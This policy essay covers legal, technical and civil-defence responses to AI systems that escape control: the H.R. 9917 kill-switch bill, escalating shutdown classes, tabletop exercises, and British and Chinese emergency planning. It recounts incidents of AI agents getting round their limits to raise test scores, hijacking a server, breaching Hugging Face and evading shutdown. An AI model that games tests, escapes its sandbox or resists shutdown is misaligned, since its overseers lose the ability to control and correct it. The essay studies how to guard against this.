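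The text doesn't explicitly require a company to test its switch. Officials could investigate a company at any time, but they wouldn't have to verify that a shutdown worked until they had ordered one. The technical standards for shutdowns, due after 180 days, would be voluntary. A company could therefore discover during an emergency that its switch was faulty, unless the secretary's rules required tests.

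The bill recognises four kinds of "covered incident":

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

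The last of these is far looser than the definition in the International AI Safety Report. It sets no minimum amount of harm, and the bill's examples include a system that alters its own safety restrictions and one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Even the coding agent that deleted a company's database might qualify if its model were large enough.

The low bar for an incident is an advantage because the secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that one "has occurred". If an incident required serious harm, the order would often come too late. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, says the power applies to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds more preventive than the bill itself.

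A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could range from suspending one account to a complete shutdown. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check this, and the secretary would report to Congress.

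The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Breaking the law could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the fine with about 15% of its revenue. For a company that size, the more serious threat is probably the clause that lets the attorney general ask a court to enforce the law.

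### The bill and the Hugging Face breach

It is doubtful that the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. The exclusion is reasonable, because developers try to make models misbehave in tests and would otherwise have to report successful tests as incidents.

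However, the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the attack took place outside the test even though it began inside it. OpenAI could reply that its agents were still working on their test tasks, and the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

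The bill has a second gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a research model that OpenAI had not released. An order might have applied to the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model, which did most of the damage.

Even if the bill had covered both models, an emergency order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The secretary would have needed to know which company to send it to, and Hugging Face cut off the agents a week before anyone knew whose they were.

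The duty to keep a working switch might have helped more. After identifying its agents, OpenAI took nine days to find and shut down the last copy of the models involved. A company can be sure of stopping a model quickly only if it knows where every copy is running. The bill doesn't mention an inventory of copies, but the secretary could require one in the rules.

### Two stalled bills

Neither H.R. 9917 nor a similar bill in the Senate has made much progress. On 26 November the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists nine Democrats and one Republican who joined as sponsors between 15 September and 5 October. Lieu thinks Congress could pass the bill before the current term ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to introduce it again.

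The next House may be more receptive. Lieu will join the Democratic leadership in January, and Moran is co-chairing a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members, which plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. But if President Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majorities required to override the veto.

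In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, under which only the companies would operate the switch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on this or two other AI bills. On 16 September Kennedy tried to speed up his bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul refused it. The Senate could still consider the bill in the usual way.

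Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exempt most such software, but the bill could still cover a company that sold enough of it built on a large enough model. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

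The two bills differ most over who can decide to use the switch. Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to the company, which can act fastest and has no political opponents to punish. But if the company refused because a shutdown would cost too much, nobody else could act. H.R. 9917 would keep the company's own controls and also let the government order a shutdown.

### When the developer can no longer stop it

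Neither approach is enough once a system is running where its developer can't reach it. Orders under H.R. 9917 would go to the AI companies it covers, not to the operators of networks or power stations. Gruetzemacher proposes a scheme for such emergencies. He distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control in cases where regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible.

In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape human control. For example, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to intervene, much as automated traders can crash a stock market in minutes. Disconnecting the AI systems from one another stops the problem. In an adversarial case, a system intentionally undermines human control and may adapt to whatever people do.

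Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. Engineers install them beforehand, they act automatically when activity passes a set limit, and people can reset them quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading goes out of range. If a circuit-breaker fails or someone tampers with it, it should disconnect the system.

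Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe steps, each requiring higher approval than the last, and keep every step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He borrows the idea from the "escalation ladders" of nuclear strategy, but uses it to keep the response proportionate rather than to signal to an opponent.

Both kinds of response come in three classes, according to how much disruption the incident justifies:

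| Class | Disruption | For an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Automatic off switches, isolation, and steps that need a person's approval | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks into separate parts, emergency control of computing | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, an international response |
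| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting infrastructure links between them | Shutting down power and production |

Gruetzemacher expects few emergencies between Class 0 and Class 1. If a system has spread beyond one data centre, it has probably spread to more than two or three. This makes a developer's own switch valuable even though it works only on the developer's computers, because using it in time could avoid a far more disruptive response.

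Responders would have trouble using the scheme in the first hours because they might not know whether they faced an accident or an adversary. OpenAI's agents don't fit either category well. They got round their limits deliberately, as an adversary would, but they did so for test scores and hardly hid from the staff.

Mistaking an adversary's actions for an accident can let the adversary regain access. OpenAI's quick reset of its hijacked server in early July would have suited an accident, but the agents were soon back on the internet. It would be safer for circuit-breakers to trip automatically and stay tripped until someone has ruled out an adversary. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar measure, keeping systems in a restricted "safe mode" after a shutdown while people check them.

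His accidental category also includes a much slower danger, in which people come to depend on AI over many years until they can no longer agree to switch it off. Circuit-breakers don't suit this passive loss of control, because there may be no sudden change to trigger them, and triggering them would cut people off from services they had forgotten how to run themselves.

### Shutting down networks and power

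Class 2 measures would themselves be a disaster. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide, roughly in order of how much damage shutting each one down would do to people: data centres, networks, robots, production and power.

He would therefore use it only as a last resort, with approval at the highest political level and extremely high confidence that the threat was real. But he concedes that officials may be unable to reach that confidence quickly. Circuit-breakers are mostly unsuitable here because a false alarm would do too much harm.

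How much confidence they need depends on whether the shutdown would work. Let D be the number of people a shutdown would kill, L the number the AI system would kill if nobody stopped it, and q the chance that the shutdown stops it. If the shutdown fails, assume that L people die in any case. A shutdown then reduces the expected number of deaths if the probability that the threat is real is above

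p* = D / (q × L + (1 − q) × D)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shutdown would kill one billion people and the system would kill all eight billion:

| Chance that the shutdown works | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 14% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 10% | 59% |

These figures are lower than "extremely high confidence" suggests because the formula assumes that leaders must decide at once and have no milder option. If they could wait a day for better evidence, or cut off one region first, they should demand more certainty before shutting everything down. The calculation also assumes that someone can estimate q, which depends on an opponent nobody has faced.

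In a 2025 assessment summarised by Gruetzemacher, Vermeer of RAND examined options for stopping a rogue AI worldwide. One is to shut down the whole internet, which Vermeer considers particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI, but he thinks it would probably keep spreading around the world.

Another option is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the earth, which can damage electronics over a wide area. Gruetzemacher thinks such a pulse could produce the conditions of a Class 2 shutdown. It would expose both the AI's computers and the equipment people rely on for water, medical care and communication. People could not simply switch damaged equipment back on, as they could after an ordinary shutdown.

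The third option is to fight the AI with other AI. A "hunter/killer" program would search for the rogue system and delete it. "Digital vermin" would multiply across computers and compete with the rogue system for computing power, though Vermeer is unsure they could do so effectively. Gruetzemacher warns that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so using one might replace one uncontrolled system with another. He calls such tools hypothetical and would use them mainly to remove what is left after containment, because they don't immediately cut a system off from what it needs.

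None of these options is a dependable substitute for stopping a system while it is still in one data centre. Preparation could make some shutdowns less harmful, for example by keeping hospitals running without networks. A government that expected a shutdown to cause fewer deaths could then order one on weaker evidence. But this preparation would not make a global shutdown more likely to work.

### Open-weight models, minimum standards and abuse

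Some people doubt that a switch would work even on the developer's own computers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that some models have already tried to avoid being switched off. Such behavior is a reason to build controls that don't rely on the model's cooperation, such as cutting power to its machines, and to use them early. It is a weak argument against having a switch, because a company without one would be even less able to stop the same model.

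Open-weight models are harder to stop because their developers can't recall them. H.R. 9917 would require a company that hosts a large open-weight model as a service, and earns enough from it, to be able to shut down that service. A developer that only publishes the weights would probably fall outside the bill's current definition, though the secretary would have to consider how companies make weights available when updating that definition. The bill wouldn't give anyone a way to find and stop copies on private machines.

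This gap would matter less if the most dangerous systems stayed on their developers' computers, as the models in the 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic incidents mostly did. But if an open-weight model became capable of the same attacks, a shutdown rule would come too late. The useful decision would be the earlier one about whether to publish the weights.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to deal with a cyber intrusion immediately.

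The Hugging Face dates show that he is right about speed, but the bill also requires companies to have their own controls, which they could use without waiting for an order. His point about a minimum is stronger where companies already do better than the law requires. OpenAI's nine-day search for copies suggests that at least one leading company was not doing very well. The minimum could also rise, since the bill would have the secretary review the shutdown rule every year.

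The article compares H.R. 9917 to the American drone rules, which it says held back an industry with years of approvals. The comparison is weak because the bill would not require a company to get approval before releasing a model. Keeping and checking a switch would cost money, but much less than delaying a product.

The most serious objection is that a government could abuse the power. Thierer expects the measure to be misused more often than it is used properly. A president could threaten to shut down a company that had criticised him or that competed with a friend's. The bill's broad definition of loss of control would make this easier, because almost any large AI company will sometimes have a model that pursues an unintended goal. The secretary could also order a company to suspend specific users the department had identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service.

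Supporters can reply that the government already has blunter powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic's models in June. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. A law written for the purpose can require a proportionate order, a report to Congress and a chance to go to court, which is better than officials improvising with a law meant for something else.

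But H.R. 9917 gives one official too much control. The secretary would update the definitions, decide that an incident had occurred, issue the order and hear the first appeal. The order would have no expiry date, the report to Congress would have no deadline, and non-public information from the company would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Congress could fix much of this without slowing the first response. It could let an order take effect immediately but expire after a week or two unless a judge extended it. It could require the secretary to publish the reasons as soon as that was safe. It could also require evidence of serious danger before the secretary shut down a whole system, while keeping the lower standard for reports and limited restrictions.

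## Emergency plans, exercises and resilience

An official with the legal power to shut down an AI system also needs to know whom to call, what will stop working and what to tell the public. An emergency plan sets this out in advance, and exercises show whether people can follow it. A shutdown does less harm when the services that use the system are resilient enough to continue without it.

### What a usable plan contains

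The table gives invented entries for a national plan. The entries in the middle column look complete, but someone using them in an emergency at night would still have to guess what to do.

| Part of the plan | Entry that looks complete | Entry that people could use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The minister | The minister, then two named deputies if nobody reaches her within 15 minutes |
| Trigger | A serious AI incident | A developer reports that copies of its model are running on computers it can't identify |
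| Legal authority | Existing emergency powers | The clause that allows the order, with a draft order attached |
| Contacts | The company's main number | Night-duty numbers that someone rings every month |
| Public messages | The press office will inform the public | Drafts that tell people which services have stopped and what to do instead |
| Fallback services | Hospitals will work manually | Paper forms on every ward, and staff who have practised with them |
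| Ending the emergency | When the danger has passed | Who checks for remaining copies, and how long networks must stay clean before anyone reconnects them |

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior German, Dutch and French officials. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

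The trigger for an emergency plan should also activate the legal powers needed to carry it out. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions fixed in advance. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to limits set by the courts. Automatic powers save time but make a badly worded trigger more dangerous.

A government's messages to the public have to compete with false ones. In February 2026 the Alan Turing Institute's security centre warned that people increasingly use AI to spread disinformation and incite violence after events such as terror attacks (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). Governments therefore have to decide in advance how people will recognise a genuine announcement, particularly if the phones are down. The officials in Shamir and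 colleagues' exercises found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

The rule for ending an emergency guards against doing so too early or too late. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after rebuilding a hijacked server in July, and its agents were soon back on the internet. A government may keep emergency powers long after it needs them.

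Companies that use AI need plans too, though theirs can be shorter. Brennen (2026) wrote the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The guidebook recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment. For the logistics company in the invented weekend incident, the plan could be a single page naming who can cancel the agent's passwords on a Sunday. The guidebook also recommends guidance on when to keep watching a system and when to stop it. Watching a runaway agent might lead responders to its other copies, but it gives the agent time to do more damage, so someone should decide in advance how long to watch before stopping it.

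### Plans that exist only on paper

Britain's 1939 War Book set out what each part of the government should do when war came. According to Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, it depended on existing emergency powers and an unbroken series of War Books dating from 1911. But Ronald Wells, a civil servant on the War Book subcommittee, describes in his memoirs an assumption that officials who had never seen the book could simply activate it. Someone who first opens a plan during an emergency has to learn it while carrying it out.

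Secrecy was one reason to limit who could read the War Book, and it also applies to plans for loss of control over AI. An AI system that has entered a ministry's network could read or delete a plan stored there. Printed copies and a small group of people who have practised the steps would reduce both risks.

Plans also go out of date. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK Government's manual for managing crises in central government, lists versions from 2010, 2013 and 2025. General arrangements for running a crisis may last that long, but a list of the companies that host a particular AI model could be wrong within weeks.

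### China's four phases

China has gone further than most countries in fitting AI into an existing emergency system. Since the early 2000s, that system has followed the formula "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is the set of emergency plans that authorities prepare at each level, and the three systems are the organisations that respond, the procedures they follow and the laws that govern them. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding.

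*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) traces how AI entered China's emergency planning. In February 2025, the new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up early warning and emergency response for AI. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of user inputs and model outputs.

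Zhang and colleagues also make proposals of their own, which China has not adopted as requirements. The table separates these from the guidelines.

| Phase | What TC260's guidelines ask of AI services | What Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in preparation before an emergency | Safety frameworks with capability thresholds; direct channels between developers and authorities |
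| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; computing providers that look for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Act swiftly on any emergency they identify | Suspending public and internal access to critically dangerous models |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess their own response | Reviews that don't assign blame; regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses |

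Zhang and colleagues mainly propose making safety frameworks compulsory. Providers of certain public AI services in China must already register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Under the proposal, they could register a model only if they had a framework and the model passed tests for catastrophic risks. This would add a check that China lacks, since its rules mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security. But like other checks before release, it could miss a model that a company uses only internally.

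The proposal is also mostly about prevention. Zhang and colleagues write that they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes, and they acknowledge that response and recovery need further measures. Their paper gives officials few instructions for the first hour of an emergency.

The system had a mild test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. This shows that the authorities can act quickly on a warning. It is weaker evidence that they could handle a loss of control, because they were restricting a product in organisations they already supervised, and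 the product wasn't resisting.

Companies' own preparations are harder to see. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published their risk evaluation results.

### Britain's missing powers

Britain has a long-established crisis system but limited means of using it against an AI company. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as quoted by Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. It also criticised heavy reliance on voluntary commitments from AI companies. TIME reports that the Centre wants officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information, and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

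The complaint was still current in June 2026. Parallel Parliament's transcript *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records an MP arguing that Britain can't "pull the plug" if a dangerous AI system attacks or takes over its data centres. The MP had proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would give the government that power as a last resort. The MP was arguing for the amendment, so this isn't an independent finding, but it agrees with the Centre's.

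The government has done more to identify the risk. A minister told parliament in February that the technology department's register of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, the public National Risk Register classes AI as a chronic risk, a category for medium- and long-term challenges. That category fits a gradual loss of jobs or skills better than an AI system that escapes control within days.

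In Britain, a risk's classification affects who is responsible for it. Each acute risk in the national security risk assessment has a lead department, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the response to major crises through a committee called COBR. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended the use of lead departments to a UK parliamentary committee, arguing that they hold the legal powers and oversee the relevant public bodies. But loss of control over AI could affect electricity, hospitals and telephones at once. The department that understands AI best would then depend on the powers of several others, so they would need to agree beforehand on who decides what.

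A review of Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, could fill some of these gaps. UK Government (2026) reports that ministers have invited views on it. New powers would still apply only to companies and equipment within British jurisdiction, and the most capable American models run mostly elsewhere.

### A rehearsal at RAND

A tabletop exercise is a quick way to find gaps like these. RAND's version takes two hours, and its 10 to 16 participants don't need to prepare. A facilitator presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants question an expert, debate what to do and agree on advice for the president. The facilitator then moves the scenario forward, usually making the crisis worse, and they decide again. Note-takers record what participants disagreed about, what information they asked for and what they wished they had.

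*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions that used the same scenario, starting in spring 2025. Players took the roles of senior officials who advise the US president on national security. By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of these took part in the same session. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

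In the opening turn, a huge cyberattack had hijacked vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way abroad. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players had to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

Their preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI system was behind it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess might have been disastrous.

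Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also considered shutting down vulnerable systems, but in every session they doubted that the United States could do this on a large scale. Nobody knew which systems most needed to be shut down, so they relied instead on the government's general list of critical sectors.

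A week later in the story, investigators established that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they did not communicate. Players in every session wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one session, players realised that they could no longer trust the telephone network they needed to coordinate a response. Players in two sessions discussed what to ask of the public, but did not reach agreement in either. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

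Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far. They wanted a detailed plan, faster analysis of AI systems and sturdier infrastructure before any such crisis.

The European sessions used a milder scenario, in which criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing. Each session put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet ministers. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project, and the ministers had no independent way to judge the model's risks. Then a rival open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, so pressuring the original developer no longer helped. The scenario involved misuse by people, but governments would depend on a developer's word in the same way during a loss of control.

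### What exercises can show

Exercises are good at exposing missing arrangements. If four groups in a row ask which systems to disconnect and nobody has a list, the government needs one, even if the scenario is unlikely. Girven of RAND said the aim of the programme, which had by then run 52 sessions of nine scenarios, was preparedness rather than prediction.

Exercises are much worse at showing whether a measure would work. Smith and colleagues' players wanted a way to counterattack, but that doesn't show that anyone could build one. The scenario's designers also decide how capable the AI is and when players learn what caused the incident. RAND's players learned after a week that AI agents were responsible, whereas OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents in a real case. And players who know that a shutdown isn't real may approve it more readily than a minister who expects patients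 to die.

Smith and colleagues suggest giving players one of the abilities they asked for, such as rapid attribution, and running the scenario again. Comparing the sessions could show whether that ability changes decisions, though a few dozen players could give only a rough answer. In a practical drill, engineers can time how long it takes to disconnect a data centre, and a duty officer can ring every number in the plan on a Sunday night.

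Exercises are also of little use if nobody acts on the findings. American nuclear operators must correct the faults that their exercises reveal, whereas participants in voluntary AI exercises are free to change nothing afterwards.

### Rehearsals inside AI companies

AI companies hold crisis exercises too, but much of what is known about them concerns politics. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

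According to Curi, the planning includes testing worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives want to influence how politicians legislate after a first disaster. This could help lawmakers avoid a panicked decision, but it also protects the companies' interests and does nothing to stop a runaway system. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies may well rehearse shutdowns too, but outsiders can't judge how good those rehearsals are without seeing the results.

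### Agreements between states

The players in all four RAND sessions wanted a private channel to China, set up before a crisis, for discussing a rogue AI system. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' simulation concluded that international agreements should also be in place beforehand, because negotiations during the simulated crisis were too slow.

Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance and keeping them ready. It cites an international limit on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. American-led negotiators had a full draft years before governments were willing to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For an AI agreement, states would settle the scope, wording and main obligations early, write it in separate parts that they could match to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies.

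A prepared treaty lets governments agree on a text before they agree to be bound by it. But they may leave the hardest questions, such as who enforces the treaty and who pays, until the emergency, when they have the least time. The Kigali example also concerns a problem that developed over decades. A prepared treaty could help states control AI in the months after a disaster, but in the first hours they need contacts they can reach immediately.

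The United States announced such a channel with China on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The channel covers AI incidents and accompanies a broader dialogue, whose next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear whether that exchange took place or anyone has tested the channel.

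If AI agents from an American company attacked Chinese power stations, Washington would want to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. A hotline could carry that message but would not by itself make it believable, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The two governments would need to agree beforehand what evidence to exchange, such as the agents' activity records, and who could check it without learning the company's secrets. A visible attempt to shut the agents down might persuade Beijing more than any message.

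Chatham House suggests that allies form rapid-response teams of technical experts, based on the international network of government AI institutes. These teams could start sooner because the institutes already work together and some of their governments share intelligence. They would be less useful in a crisis that required help from a rival.

### Keeping essential services running

Resilience matters whether or not these diplomatic efforts succeed. RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies build AI agents into more systems. Society would then need to keep functioning during them, as it does during storms.

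Each essential service needs its own fallback. A power company needs staff who can operate substations by hand and restart generators without power from the rest of the grid. Shops can accept cash, and banks can let cards work offline for small payments. A supermarket chain can keep a standard delivery list so that lorries still leave the warehouse when the ordering system fails. Hospitals and pharmacies need stocks of essential medicines and printed records of patients who can't safely miss a dose.

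These fallbacks depend on one another. A hospital generator needs fuel, and the supplier may need a telephone to take the order and a working payment system to fill the tanker. Testing each service separately would miss these dependencies. In the United States, Trump's Super Intelligence Force is already examining several of these sectors together, so it could identify them.

Manual operation also requires people who remember how to do it. A company could maintain this skill by running the service without AI for a few hours every month, although this would reduce efficiency somewhat.

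Recovery begins with backups that the intruder couldn't reach, because an AI system that controls a network can delete any backup connected to that network. Responders also have to choose a backup from before the intrusion, or they may restore the intruder's hidden programs along with the data. Power and communications usually have to come back early, since other repairs depend on them. An organisation can't be sure that it can restore its systems from a backup until it has done so.

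### Whether resilience makes containment easier

Fallback services reduce harm and also make it easier to order a shutdown. Suppose a data centre handles ambulance calls, so disconnecting it would kill 20 people, but would certainly stop an AI system that would otherwise kill 200. Disconnecting saves lives on average only if the threat has more than a 10% chance of being real. If dispatchers can switch to radios and paper maps, so that only two people die, the threshold falls to 1%. An official could then act on an early, uncertain alarm, while the system is still in one place.

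The same reasoning applies to companies. A written submission to the UK Parliament on a British bill warned that without a duty to maintain fallbacks, operators have an incentive to keep compromised AI systems running, because shutting them down would black out the service.

This benefit depends on the fallback working. If the radios fail, an official who disconnects the data centre at a 5% probability loses 20 lives to save an average of ten. An untested fallback can therefore be worse than admitting there is none.

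The main objection to resilience is that it does little against the worst cases. A hostile system could attack the backups before anyone noticed it, or outlast a hospital's supplies. If it could kill people directly, for example with an engineered disease, paper records and cash would hardly matter. In the second turn of Smith and colleagues' game, players feared that infrastructure was already too badly compromised to recover easily.

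Defenders of resilience can reply that some of the worst cases would begin as smaller ones. If good fallbacks let an official disconnect a single data centre on the first night, she may never face a Class 2 shutdown of networks and power. This argument depends on people noticing the system early, as Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents. If the system stays hidden until it has spread, disconnecting any single data centre would achieve little.
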